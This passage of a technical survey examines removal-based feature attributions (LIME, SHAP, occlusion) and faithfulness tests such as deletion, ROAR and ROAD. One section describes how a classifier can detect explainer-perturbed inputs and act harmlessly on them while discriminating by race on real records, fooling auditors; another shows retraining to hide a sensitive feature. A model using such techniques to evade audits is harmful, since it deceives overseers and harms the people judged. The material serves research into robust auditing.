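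Carter and colleagues take the 95.0% in the fifth row as proof that the pixels carry real statistical signals, which a classifier can learn and apply to new photographs. But the first network's predictions determined which pixels to keep, even in the test photographs. The positions of those pixels may therefore reveal its prediction, much as a mask in the shape of sunglasses reveals the sunglasses, and a new network could learn to use the positions.

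The pizza result is more useful as a hypothesis to test. If the network relies on round plates, it should mislabel photographs of other food on round plates, and anyone can check this without blanking out part of an image. The models in these experiments are also old and small by today's standards. A current language model's training data includes many fragments and garbled questions, so fewer texts with words blanked out will be unfamiliar to it.

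### A classifier that recognises the probe

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that someone can exploit unfamiliar inputs. They imagined a company that wants to use a discriminatory classifier and knows that a regulator will examine it with LIME or SHAP.

1. It takes real records and makes altered copies of them, in the way LIME or SHAP would.
2. It trains a detector to tell the real records from the altered ones.
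3. It builds a classifier that applies the discriminatory rule to whatever the detector considers real, and a harmless rule to everything else.

The experiments used tables of data rather than images or texts. One table described 6,172 defendants in Florida. The discriminatory rule used only race to predict who would reoffend, and the harmless rule used an invented feature unrelated to race. In the test against LIME, the combined classifier agreed with the discriminatory rule on every held-out defendant, yet LIME ranked the invented feature first for all of them. For one defendant, race's weight went from −0.42 to 0, and the invented feature's weight went from 0 to 0.42.

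SHAP was harder to fool. The attack stopped race from ranking first for 84% of the defendants, and the detector's errors made the classifier depart from the discriminatory rule in 9% of cases. This version of SHAP replaced removed features with values from typical records. Replacing them with zeros made the attack more effective, presumably because the altered records were easier to detect. A grey patch in a photograph is also easy to detect, so image classifiers are probably no safer.

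LIME's scores were correct for the altered records, where the classifier did use the invented feature, and all three premises of the first argument hold. Yet the regulator would still approve a classifier that judges every real defendant by race. An accurate account of a model's outputs on unfamiliar inputs can therefore be useless for answering a question about its ordinary behaviour. The example doesn't show that ordinary training produces such models, because somebody had to build this one deliberately.

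Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, work out how much freedom such an attacker has. Take two models whose outputs differ by at most $\delta$ on realistic inputs and never exceed $B$ in size. Let $Q$ be the probability that an input is realistic once its gaps have been filled. Then the models' outputs for a partial input, $v(S)$ and $v'(S)$, satisfy

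$$|v(S) - v'(S)| \le \delta\,Q + 2B\,(1-Q).$$

Suppose the outputs are probabilities, so $B$ is 1, and $\delta$ is 0.02. If every filled input is realistic, the two outputs can differ by at most 0.02. If one in ten is unrealistic, the limit rises to about 0.22. If half are unrealistic, the limit exceeds 1, so it doesn't rule out any difference between two probabilities.

In theory, conditional replacement makes $Q$ equal to 1, so two models that agree on all realistic inputs must get the same attributions. Fixed and independent replacement guarantee this only if the models agree on every possible input. Lin and colleagues cite a study by Frye and colleagues in which conditional replacement exposed features that a manipulated model had hidden. However, conditional replacement can also make the attributions change more when the input changes slightly. Researchers are still looking for other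 defences, such as *SHLIME* (2025).

The formula gives the worst case. Ordinary training, unlike an attack, isn't designed to produce it, so we still need to measure how much ordinary models' answers differ on blanked inputs.

### Training the same model several times

A direct test of Hase and colleagues' second premise would vary the seed and the method of removal together.

1. Train the same design on the same data with, say, ten seeds.
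2. Keep only inputs for which all ten models give nearly the same output.
3. Explain each output with several kinds of removal, such as grey patches, independent replacement and infilling, but with the same features and the same way of calculating scores.
4. For each kind of removal, measure how well the ten explanations agree.
5. Explain one model repeatedly, to see how much of the disagreement comes from the explanation method's own random sampling.

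If their premise is right, explanations should agree less when removal produces stranger inputs, and agree more after Counterfactual Training. If agreement stays about the same in both cases, the disagreement probably comes mainly from differences in what the models learned rather than from unfamiliar inputs.

No published study seems to have done all of this. Hase and colleagues came close, with ten seeds and five ways of removing tokens, but they measured the models' accuracy on shortened texts rather than the agreement between explanations. Jain and colleagues compared explanations from networks with different starting weights, but changed the type of network along with the method of removal.

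The most thorough test on text is by Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*. They trained pairs of classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights, using four pretrained language models and four datasets. The two classifiers in a pair gave the same label for 88% to 98% of the texts. For those texts, the researchers compared the quarter of tokens that Kernel SHAP ranked highest for each classifier, with removed tokens replaced by the "unknown word" token. The average Jaccard similarity between the two lists was 65%, compared with about 14% for random lists. A similarity of 65% means that the lists shared nearly four tokens out of five.

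Zafar and colleagues count this as a failure, because models that behave alike should get the same explanation. It could also count as a reasonable success, because the similarity fell to 29% when they compared a trained classifier with one whose final layers were still random, so most of the agreement came from training. For integrated gradients, the similarity fell only from 56% to 50%, so training accounted for little of the agreement. But the two trained classifiers shared the same pretrained part, which does most of the processing of an odd token, and only their final layers started from different weights. Models that differ throughout might agree less. The unit of attribution also matters, since *More Than Words* (2021) found attributions to whole sentences more stable than attributions to tokens in most of its tests.

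A recent study of images has the same limitation. In *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) trained ten versions each of six networks to predict how authentic people find AI-generated pictures. One of their explanation methods was LIME, with removed regions filled with the picture's mean colour. Maps from versions of the same network mostly agreed, while maps from different networks agreed only weakly, even when the networks predicted about equally well. The versions of each network shared all their pretrained layers, so a filled region produced the same internal features in each, and only the last step could respond differently.

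The repeated explanations in step 5 are necessary because sampling alone can give one prediction several different attributions (*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, 2026). *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) trained five networks on data from each of several online courses and explained the outputs for 100 students. Changing the network's seed changed the importance scores a lot, but changing the explanation method's seed changed them much less, so sampling was a minor factor in that case. That study didn't compare kinds of removal either.

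Even the full test would need careful interpretation, because high agreement can have a bad cause. In the example from Janzing and his co-authors, two models use different inputs but give the same outputs on all the data. Independent replacement credits only the input that each model uses, so the two explanations disagree completely, and both are right. Conditional replacement splits the credit equally between the inputs in both models, so its explanations agree perfectly, but only because they no longer depend on which input the model uses.

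## Does plausible filler explain the model or the data?

In the example from Janzing and his co-authors, the two inputs were always equal. Real features usually predict each other only partly. In that case, conditional replacement still gives credit to a feature the model ignores, but less of it. Researchers disagree about whether this is a mistake.

### Two correlated features

Suppose a model computes $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$ and ignores $x_2$. Both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.8. For the input (1, 1), the output is 1. If we know only that $x_2$ is 1, the expected value of $x_1$ is 0.8.

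| Features kept | Independent replacement | Conditional replacement |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ only | 0 | 0.8 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

With independent replacement, the Shapley values are

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(1-0) + \tfrac12(1-0) = 1, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(0-0) + \tfrac12(1-1) = 0.$$

With conditional replacement, they are

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(1-0) + \tfrac12(1-0.8) = 0.6, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(0.8-0) + \tfrac12(1-1) = 0.4.$$

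The scores of 1 and 0 are useful to someone who wants to change the output or repair the model, because they show that editing $x_2$ has no effect. The scores of 0.6 and 0.4 describe how much an observer can learn about the output from each feature. They suit someone who has to predict the output from an incomplete record, since knowing $x_2$ alone raises the best guess from 0 to 0.8.

Conditional scores can look very odd to anyone who reads them as describing the model's formula. If $x_1$ is 0 and $x_2$ is 1, the output equals its average of 0, and independent replacement gives both features a score of zero. Conditional replacement gives $x_1$ a score of −0.4 and $x_2$ a score of 0.4, because the value of $x_2$ raises the expected output and $x_1$ is then lower than expected.

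The credit for $x_2$ comes from combining plausible filler with Shapley values. Occlusion would give $x_2$ a score of zero, because replacing it in the complete input doesn't change the model's output. Shapley values also cover the case where $x_1$ is missing, and there $x_2$ helps to fill it in. So with plausible filler, occlusion never credits an unused feature, but it can underrate a used one, as it does here by giving $x_1$ only 0.2.

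### The case for realistic inputs

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) defend conditional replacement in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. They argue that two models with the same outputs on the data manifold, roughly the set of inputs that could really occur, should get the same explanation even if their formulas differ.

Their main example is a model that uses a person's sex. If the other fields together reveal it, someone can rewrite the model to infer sex from them instead of reading the field. The new model makes the same prediction for everyone as before, but independent replacement now gives sex a score of zero, while conditional replacement gives it the same score as in the old model.

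To test this, they trained a network on US census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They then trained it further, penalizing any change in its output when only the sex field changed. The second network made the same predictions as the first for 98.5% of the data and was equally accurate. Independent replacement gave sex an average score of zero in the second network, while conditional replacement gave similar explanations for both networks.

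Unlike the attack by Slack and colleagues, this one doesn't need a model that behaves differently on altered records. The zero correctly shows that the second network doesn't respond to the sex field, but it would mislead an auditor who took it to mean that the predictions no longer depended on sex in any way. The conditional score would also give sex some credit for a network that never saw the field but used working hours, if men and women worked different hours. The score can't show whether the network uses hours as a stand-in for sex or for some other reason.

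A second experiment supports conditional replacement more directly. Frye and colleagues generated records with 20 features, all noisy readings of one hidden value that was either 0 or 1. In 1% of the records, the first five features showed the opposite value, which made these records outliers. A standard outlier detector found all of them. The correct explanation of an outlier should rank those five features highest. Independent replacement failed to rank them highest in about a quarter of cases with the least noise and in two-thirds with the most. Conditional replacement failed far less often. Independent replacement does worse because it mixes values from different records, which breaks the pattern in the data and creates new outliers.

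They also tested whether an accurate model's conditional scores show how informative each feature is, as Covert and colleagues' argument about probabilities implies. To predict whether people had taken LSD from ten yes-or-no survey answers about other drugs, they trained 1,024 separate models, one for each subset of the answers, and measured how much accuracy each answer added. The results agreed with the conditional scores of a single model trained on all ten answers. This is good evidence that researchers can use conditional scores to study data. But it also supports the critics, because the explanation of a perfect model depends only on the data.

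### Faults in both versions

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues call the choice between the two versions a "catch-22" in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020). Independent replacement tests a model on combinations of features it has learned nothing about. In their example, a model's third feature is the product of the first two, as with the length, width and area of a room. Replacing the area independently can produce a room of 2 by 3 metres with an area of 50 square metres.

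Conditional replacement avoids such rooms, but someone has to model how all the features depend on one another. The scores also depend on which features the explainer decides to count. Kumar and colleagues prove this for a dataset that contains the same feature twice. In the correlated example, suppose $x_3$ is an exact copy of $x_2$, and the model ignores both. The only used feature, $x_1$, comes first in a third of the orders and adds 1. In the rest, it follows at least one of the copies and adds 0.2. Its score is

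$$\tfrac13 \times 1 + \tfrac23 \times 0.2 \approx 0.47,$$

down from 0.6. The two copies get about 0.27 each, so together the unused features now outscore the used one. The model, its output and the information in the data are all unchanged. Two auditors could therefore reach different conclusions about a sensitive feature because only one of them listed a second column that repeats it.

Some of their objections have nothing to do with correlation. For example, a model with one standard normal feature and the formula $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$ has an average output of 0 and an output of 2 at $x = 1$, so the feature scores 2 there under either version. Someone who wants a higher output might conclude from this score that increasing $x$ would help, but the output is already at its maximum. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) makes a related criticism. It calls a feature relevant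 if the feature appears in at least one rule that guarantees the output and has no unnecessary conditions. The paper proves that, for models with yes-or-no inputs and outputs, an irrelevant feature can get a higher Shapley value than a relevant one. So even a correct choice of filler wouldn't make Shapley values suitable for every purpose.

### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between the two versions depends on the purpose. They recommend independent replacement for explaining a particular model and conditional replacement for learning about the world that produced the data, and they include one experiment for each.

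In the first experiment, the researchers trained a linear model of the log-odds that a borrower would default, ranked each loan applicant's features by their scores, and set up to ten of them to their averages, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster when the features were ranked by independent replacement. This was almost certain to happen, because in a linear model a feature's independent score is exactly how much the output changes when that feature moves to its average. The experiment illustrates what the score means, but it gives little guidance on what real applicants should do, since they may be unable to change one feature without changing others.

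For the second purpose, they used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients. They picked 40 genes at random and simulated each patient's response to a drug as the sum of those genes' activity plus noise, so they knew which genes affected the response. Then they trained a Lasso model, a linear model that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes than independent scores did. The Lasso model may keep a gene that is only correlated with the true one, but conditional scores spread credit across the correlated group, so the true gene can still receive some.

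But a researcher can also spread the credit by choosing a different model. Elastic Net, a linear model that shares weight among correlated features, did about as well with independent replacement. It took seconds to fit, while calculating the conditional scores took six hours. Someone studying genes can safely change the model because it is only a tool, but a bank's applicant needs an explanation of the model the bank used.

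Chen and colleagues also trained a linear model to predict deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Conditional replacement gave credit to body mass index, which the model didn't use. They suggest this could help find hidden reliance on a sensitive feature, but add that checking the correlations directly would also work.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice as a "source of controversy" and runs its own fairness test on US census data with both versions.

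### Pixels and words

For two neighbouring pixels, the correlation might be 0.99 instead of 0.8. The conditional scores would then be 0.505 and 0.495, which would hardly show which pixel the model used. If nine identical unused pixels each had this correlation with the used pixel, the used pixel would score about 0.11 and the others about 0.10 each. The map would show a smooth patch even though the model used only one pixel.

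This loss of detail usually doesn't matter if someone only wants to know which region is important. It matters more when the features that predict each other are different things. Suppose a sentiment classifier uses only the last word of "The soup was cold and the waiter was rude". If "rude" is removed, "cold" makes a language model more likely to fill the gap with "slow" or "unfriendly" than with "charming". The classifier's output then stays negative, so "cold" gets credit for an output it didn't directly influence.

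A better language model won't remove this effect. It may even strengthen the effect, because it will capture subtler links between the visible words and the missing one.

### Changing the filling model

Conditional scores also depend on how accurately the filling model captures the data distribution. In the two-feature example, the unused feature scores half the correlation. A filling model that estimates the correlation as 0.5 instead of 0.8 would give the used feature 0.75 and the unused feature 0.25, although the explained model and the data are the same.

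Frye and colleagues measured such errors by comparing the estimated output for a partial input with the model's output for the complete input. As in training a surrogate, the average squared difference is smallest for correct conditional replacement, though usually not zero. For the drug survey, they could compute this minimum. Subtracting it from the average squared difference and taking the square root gives the last column.

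| Estimate of the output for a partial input | Average squared difference | Typical error in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Independent replacement | 0.0634 | 0.14 |
| Filling by a generative model | 0.0536 | 0.10 |
| Surrogate trained to match the outputs | 0.0441 | 0.02 |
| Correct conditional replacement | 0.0436 | 0 |

The generative model was far from the correct values even with only ten yes-or-no features. Plausible filler can therefore give noticeably wrong conditional scores, though this result doesn't show how well a current image generator would do. The surrogate did much better on this dataset.

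For photographs, a simple check is to repeat a study with another inpainter. Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026) did this in *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description*, which uses a method called counterfactual semantic saliency to compare how people and 19 models describe pictures.

1. A language model lists the objects in a photograph, and a segmentation program outlines them.
2. An image generator, Nano Banana 2, removes one object at a time. This gave 1,306 edited versions of 307 scenes.
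3. Each model describes every picture five times, in one sentence. About ten people also describe each picture, and nobody sees two versions of the same scene.
4. The researchers convert the descriptions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. An object's score is one minus the average similarity between descriptions of the scene with it and without it.

In 73% of scenes, two groups of people agreed on which object's removal changed the description most. The models agreed with people in 57% to 65% of scenes. Large, central and visually striking objects affected the models' descriptions more than people's, while the presence of a person affected the models' descriptions less.

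These differences could have come from the way Nano Banana 2 fills gaps. Wen and colleagues removed the same objects again with MAT, a different type of inpainter that sometimes leaves visible traces, and retested all 19 models. The models still agreed with people significantly less often than people agreed with each other, and all four differences in what affected the descriptions remained.

This is useful evidence that the overall findings don't depend on one generator. It is weaker evidence about individual objects, because the researchers don't report how closely the two inpainters' scores agreed for each object. They did report this when they changed the program that converts descriptions into numbers, and found rank correlations of about 0.95. They also don't mention collecting new human descriptions of the MAT pictures. If the models saw one set of edits and people saw the other, differences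 between the edits could explain some of the disagreement between models and people.

The generator sometimes changed other parts of the picture along with the object. When it removed a television, for example, it also removed the pink light on the wall. These changes were only weakly related to the object's size, with a correlation of −0.17 between size and a measure of how well the rest of the picture stayed the same. They also affected people and nearly all the models to a similar degree, so they probably don't explain why size matters more to the models.

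### When the selection gives away the class

Another problem, label leakage, can occur even with perfect filler. Many explanations show only the highest-scoring features, such as the most important sentences in a medical record. The choice of features can then reveal the class, even if the features themselves don't.

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) describes an extreme case. Some methods train one network to select features and another to predict the class from the selection. The two can develop a code in which, for example, the first keeps the top-left pixel for every cat and the bottom-right pixel for every dog, so the second needs only the pixel's position. The paper proves that a single selected feature is enough for such a code when there are at least as many features as classes and the input determines the class.

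*Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) shows that ordinary attributions can leak too. LIME and SHAP score features for or against a chosen class, so the highest-scored features tend to leave out evidence against it. In one of the paper's examples, a patient's notes contain "denies chest pain", and the patient's chance of returning to hospital is 55% given the full record. If the explanation leaves out "denies", the chance may appear to be 80%.

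The proof uses two features. The first, $x_1$, is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and the second is always 0.5. The probability of class 1 is their average. Suppose that $x_1$ is 0.2, so the probability of class 1 is 0.35, and that an explanation may show only one feature.

| True class | Feature shown | Probability of the true class, given both features | Probability given the feature shown |
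|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $x_2 = 0.5$ | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 0 | $x_1 = 0.2$ | 0.65 | 0.65 |

When the true class is 1, the explanation hides the low value of $x_1$, so class 1 looks more likely than it is. Anyone who knows the rule for choosing the feature can also infer from a visible 0.2 that the class must be 0. All the values in the last column are correct conditional probabilities, so the problem is how the method selects features rather than how it fills gaps.

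A method can leak the true class only if it has access to that class. If the method explains the model's predicted class instead, Jethani and colleagues prove that the selected features can't, on average, predict the true class better than all the features do. But an individual explanation can make the model look more confident than it is. If a model predicts a 52% risk of death for a patient, and a doctor reads only the sentences that support that prediction, the doctor may miss facts that would change the treatment.

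Their remedy is to score features by how well they preserve the probabilities of all classes. For a set of features $S$, the method SHAP-KL uses

$$v(S) = -D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p(y \mid x)\,\|\,p(y \mid x_S)\bigr),$$

the negative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probabilities for the full input and those for the partial one. Hiding "denies" would lower this value, because it would move the probability away from 55%.

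The researchers tested ten methods on heart recordings, images of the retina and hospital discharge notes. When methods had access to the true class, the top features often predicted it better than the full input did, which leakage would make possible. When methods used the predicted class instead, the results were less clear. Methods that consider all classes ranked first on the heart recordings and the retina images, but LIME narrowly beat them on the notes. Two of these three differences were too small to mean much.

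Leakage can also pass checks designed to catch it. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) built fake explanations of film-review classifications from the predicted label alone, without examining how the model had reached it. A separate evaluator that saw only ten selected tokens per review reached 83.7% accuracy, which was enough to pass the benchmark's test for explanations that encode the label.

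### Purpose and measurement

In the two-feature example, we can't determine by experiment whether $x_2$ should score 0 or 0.4, because the two scores measure different things. When the goal is to explain a particular model, the argument for independent replacement is stronger, provided the model's outputs on the mixed inputs are sensible.

Researchers can test both that condition and the quality of the filler. The squared difference that Frye and colleagues used doesn't require knowing the correct conditional distribution, so it can rank several inpainters or language models on the same classifier. Researchers can also compare the scores that each object or word gets with different fillers. If the scores differ, a high score may reflect what the filler generated rather than the model or the data.

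Reporting scores from both independent and conditional replacement would often help. If the sex field scores zero with independent replacement and clearly more with conditional replacement, the model probably doesn't use the field, but its predictions still vary with sex. An auditor could then look for the fields responsible. This works only if the conditional scores are accurate, which is easier with a 13-column table than with a photograph.

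## Can an explanation be tested without removing features again?

Different replacements can give different attributions of the same prediction, and usually nobody knows the correct scores. The most common tests of faithfulness therefore check whether the features that an attribution ranks highest really affect the output. They do this by removing those features, so they need a replacement value too.

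### Deletion, insertion and their equivalents for text

The deletion test removes features one after another, highest score first, and records the output at each step. If the attribution is faithful, the output should fall quickly. The insertion test starts from an input made entirely of filler and restores the features in the same order, so the output should rise quickly. Let $D$ be the set of all $d$ features, $T_k$ the $k$ features with the highest scores, and $v(S)$, as before, the output when only the features in $S$ are present. Then

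$$\text{Deletion} = \frac1d\sum_{k=1}^{d} v(D \setminus T_k), \qquad \text{Insertion} = \frac1d\sum_{k=1}^{d} v(T_k).$$

A good attribution has a low deletion score and a high insertion score. Some researchers remove the lowest-scored features first instead of running the insertion test. This produces the same altered images in reverse order.

For text, researchers often use two related measures from ERASER, a benchmark that DeYoung and colleagues introduced in 2020. If an explanation selects a set of words $T$,

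$$\text{Comprehensiveness} = v(D) - v(D \setminus T), \qquad \text{Sufficiency} = v(D) - v(T).$$

A good explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because removing the important words should lower the output a lot, and low sufficiency, because keeping only those words should nearly preserve the output. In the earlier "not bad" example, selecting "not" gives a comprehensiveness of 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60 and a sufficiency of 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30. Selecting "bad" gives a comprehensiveness of 0.30 and a sufficiency of 0.60, so "not" is better on both measures.

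All four measures use $v(S)$, as do removal-based attributions, so whoever runs the test has to decide again what the model receives in place of the missing features.

### Each attribution wins its own test

For the earlier two-pixel model, $3x_1 + x_2$, and an image with brightnesses of 0.5 and 1.0, occlusion with black gives the pixels scores of 1.5 and 1.0. Occlusion with grey gives them 0 and 0.5, which reverses their order. The table shows both attributions' scores on the deletion test, where lower is better.

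| Attribution | Ranked first | Deletion score with black | Deletion score with grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with black | first pixel | 0.50 | 2.25 |
| Occlusion with grey | second pixel | 0.75 | 2.00 |

Each attribution wins the test that uses its own filling.

In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) found a milder version of this effect in a real network. They used the same four fillings to calculate Shapley values and to run deletion tests. In three of the tests, the attribution with the matching filling scored best, and in the fourth it was 0.0007 behind the best. The advantage was small, at most 0.015 in average probability. In a related test, even Shapley values with a mismatched filling beat every other kind of attribution, which the researchers find reassuring. But Shapley values and deletion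 tests both remove features, so such a test may favour Shapley values over methods that don't, whichever filling each uses.

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues defend matching in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*. Many attributions have meaning only relative to a reference, so they think a test that uses a different replacement can be biased. This fits the first view, but a matched test can't show which reference is better. In the table, the matched tests confirm only that each attribution is correct about its own reference.

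### Rankings that change with the filling

Picard and colleagues measured how much the choice of filling affects comparisons of attribution methods. They tested more than 15 methods on ResNet-50, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs and the eleven fillings described earlier. The deletion test ranked the methods very differently depending on the filling, and the rankings were equally unreliable on a vision transformer. Someone promoting a method could therefore look for a filling with which it ranks first.

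The insertion test gave much more stable rankings for ResNet-50, but perhaps for a bad reason. It starts from pure filler, and on average 80% of its score came from images that were out-of-distribution for the network. The deletion test starts from the photograph, so most of its score came from more familiar images. The insertion test may therefore reward methods that make the image recognisable in the fewest steps, which aren't necessarily the methods that find what the network uses in a complete photograph.

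Picard and colleagues also analyze linear models mathematically. Saliency scores each pixel by how sensitive the output is to it, which in a linear model is the pixel's weight. SmoothGrad averages this sensitivity over noisy copies of the image and gives the same result. Occlusion with black, RISE and integrated gradients from a black image instead rank pixels by weight times brightness. The paper's first proposition is that these three methods are among the best if the deletion test replaces removed pixels with black. The second is that saliency and SmoothGrad are best if the test adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each removed pixel.

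The second proposition has the direction reversed. The noise brightens a pixel by 0.5 on average, which raises the output if the pixel's weight is positive, so removing the pixels with the largest weights first gives the highest deletion score, not the lowest. The proposition would be correct for noise that darkened the pixels. The broader conclusion still holds because the best order depends on the filling.

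None of the standard fillings is a safe choice, because those that remove more information also make the image less familiar. Plausible filler has a different problem, which Picard and colleagues illustrate with the snow example. If a network relies on snow, a correct attribution ranks the snow first. The deletion test removes the snow, but an inpainter fills the gap with more snow to match the scene. The output hardly changes, so the correct attribution gets a poor score.

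### Retraining on the blanked images

ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), which Hooker and colleagues introduced in 2019, trains a new network on the altered images to try to bring them within its training distribution.

1. An attribution method scores the pixels of every image in the training and test sets.
2. The procedure replaces a share of each image's pixels, highest scores first, with a fixed value.
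3. A new network trains on the altered training images and classifies the altered test images.
4. The researchers compare its accuracy with the accuracy after random removal. A larger drop means that the method found more informative pixels.

Many popular methods did no better than random removal in Hooker and colleagues' tests. Cai and colleagues got the same result for three common methods on three collections of small images, but they think the test is at fault.

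One reason is that the retrained network can use any remaining feature, including those the original network ignored. In Janzing and his co-authors' example with two equal inputs, removing the one the model uses leaves the other, so a retrained model would be as accurate as before. ROAR would then give a poor score to an attribution that correctly identified the only input the original model used. In effect, ROAR tests whether an attribution covers all the useful information in the data.

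Negative scores are another problem for ROAR. Suppose a network treats pointed ears as evidence for "wolf" but as stronger evidence for "husky". The ears may then get a negative score for "wolf". ROAR removes the highest scores first, so the ears stay in the picture, and the new network can learn to recognise wolves by them. In one experiment, Cai and colleagues removed the largest scores regardless of sign, and accuracy was 6% lower than with random removal.

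They recommend keeping the highest-scored features and blanking the rest. They freeze most of the original network and retrain only its last layer, on a tenth of the training images. This is about 100 times faster than full retraining and stays closer to the original model. They expected integrated gradients to come first because it compares the image with an explicit reference, and it did on all three small collections. They count this agreement in favour of the test, but the test fills its gaps with that same reference, which gives integrated gradients an advantage. Even with this advantage, integrated gradients doesn't always win. On ImageNet, it scored 21.5 for ResNet-50 but only 3.3 for a transformer, where SmoothGrad scored 14.4.

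### When the mask reveals the class

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution*, describe another way ROAR can go wrong. Suppose a network is trained to classify whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good attribution marks the object, and ROAR blanks it out. The new network can still get the answer from the position of the blank. Its accuracy doesn't fall, so the good attribution gets a poor score.

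The researchers also tested real images by training a network on the masks alone, which record the positions of the removed pixels but no colours. With masks from a version of integrated gradients, the network classified almost 80% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, compared with 85% for a network given the full images. This strengthens the earlier suspicion that the networks Carter and colleagues trained on 5% of the pixels could infer the class from the pixels' positions.

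Rong and colleagues describe the leak with mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If $C$ is the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the image after filling, then

$$I(x';C) = I(x';C \mid M) + I(M;C) - I(M;C \mid x').$$

The left side is what a retrained network can learn about the class. The first term on the right is what the pixel values add once the mask is known, and this is what the test should measure. The second term is what the mask alone reveals about the class. The last term, which is subtracted, is what the mask would add for someone who already has the filled image. A flat grey filling makes the mask visible in the image, so the last term is zero and the left side includes everything the mask reveals about the class.

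A filling that hides the mask should reduce the leak. Rong and colleagues set each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four nearest and 1/12 for each diagonal one. Because some neighbours are also missing, they solve the equations for all the missing pixels together, then add a little noise. A small network trained to detect filled pixels found nearly all of them when the filling was flat, but made far more mistakes when it was a weighted average. The resulting test, ROAD (RemOve And Debias), uses the original network without retraining.

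The table shows how well different versions of the test agreed on the ranking of eight attribution methods, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Versions compared | Flat filling | Neighbour filling |
|---|---|---|
| Highest scores first and lowest first, with retraining | −0.09 | 0.59 |
| Highest scores first and lowest first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.54 |
| With and without retraining, highest scores first | 0.14 | 0.86 |
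| With and without retraining, lowest scores first | 0.05 | 0.95 |

With neighbour filling, retraining barely changes the ranking, so it seems unnecessary. Skipping it cuts the time to test one attribution method from about 100 minutes to 42 seconds.

However, two tests that fill the gaps in the same way can produce the same wrong ranking. The eight methods were also versions of only two basic methods, and the photographs were tiny. In a large photograph, filling a wide gap by averaging the neighbouring pixels would produce a smooth patch that a network could probably recognise.

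### Combining both removal orders

Blücher and colleagues tried 40 versions of the removal test, combining five ways of filling the removed regions, four numbers of superpixels and two differently trained copies of ResNet-50. Removing the highest-scoring features first produced 17 different rankings of the same attribution methods, and removing the lowest-scoring first produced 23.

For each version, they measure the average probability of the original class as they remove superpixels in random order. This number, here called $R$, doesn't depend on any attribution. They treat a low $R$ as a sign that the altered images are outside the range the network can handle. In the versions with the lowest $R$, a random ranking beat established attribution methods.

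$R$ also limits what each test can show. Probabilities can't fall below 0, so an attribution can improve on a random order by at most $R$ in the deletion test. They can't exceed 1, so the largest possible improvement in the insertion test is $1-R$. If $R$ is 0.2, deletion leaves little room to tell good methods from bad ones, while insertion leaves a lot. Adding the two improvements cancels $R$:

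$$(R - \text{Deletion}) + (\text{Insertion} - R) = \text{Insertion} - \text{Deletion}.$$

The researchers call this the symmetric relevance gain. It reduced the number of rankings from 17 and 23 to 7, and the remaining disagreements were about neighbouring or low-ranked methods.

A high $R$ is ambiguous, though, because a filling that removes almost nothing also leaves the images easy to recognise. The formula also cancels only $R$, and a filling can still change which features seem important. In the two-pixel example, the gain with black is 1.5 if the first pixel comes first and 1.0 if the second does. With grey, the gains are 0 and 0.5 respectively, so each attribution still has the higher gain when tested with its own filling. Picard and colleagues later calculated the gain for 12 attribution methods and 10 fillings, and found that the rankings still changed with the filling. They think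 the earlier results looked stable because Blücher and colleagues hadn't included fillings that remove a lot of information.

Researchers still use the difference between insertion and deletion scores. *READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) used it to evaluate attributions for a video classifier, once with missing regions set to the clip's mean colour and once with their tokens dropped. One setting of the paper's method controls how strongly it discounts a region when the network's layers disagree about it. Weakening this discount improved the score for locating evidence within frames when the test used the mean colour, but reduced it when the test dropped tokens. A developer who ran only one of the tests could easily have chosen a setting that suited that test's way of removing regions rather than the model.

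### Preparing the model for the test

Before testing any attribution, *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes a copy of the model on inputs with random parts missing, up to a share $\beta$ of the features. The missing parts don't depend on an attribution, so this training can't teach the copy to infer the class from an attribution's mask. The same copy can test every attribution method, whereas ROAR needs a new network for each one.

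The test then removes a random part of the features that the attribution selected, but never more than the copy saw missing during fine-tuning. If the attribution selects $s$ of $n$ features and the test would normally remove a share $\alpha$ of them, it removes the share

$$\min\left(\alpha,\ \frac{\beta n}{s}\right).$$

For example, suppose an attribution selects 98 of an image's 196 patches and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The test would normally remove 49 patches, but if $\beta$ is 0.1, it can remove only 19.

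To check the test itself, the researchers damaged an attribution method's scores with increasing amounts of randomness, so they knew the correct ranking, from least to most damaged. On images, texts and time series, F-Fidelity recovered this ranking better than earlier tests did. Plain removal sometimes rated completely random scores above scores that matched the known explanation.

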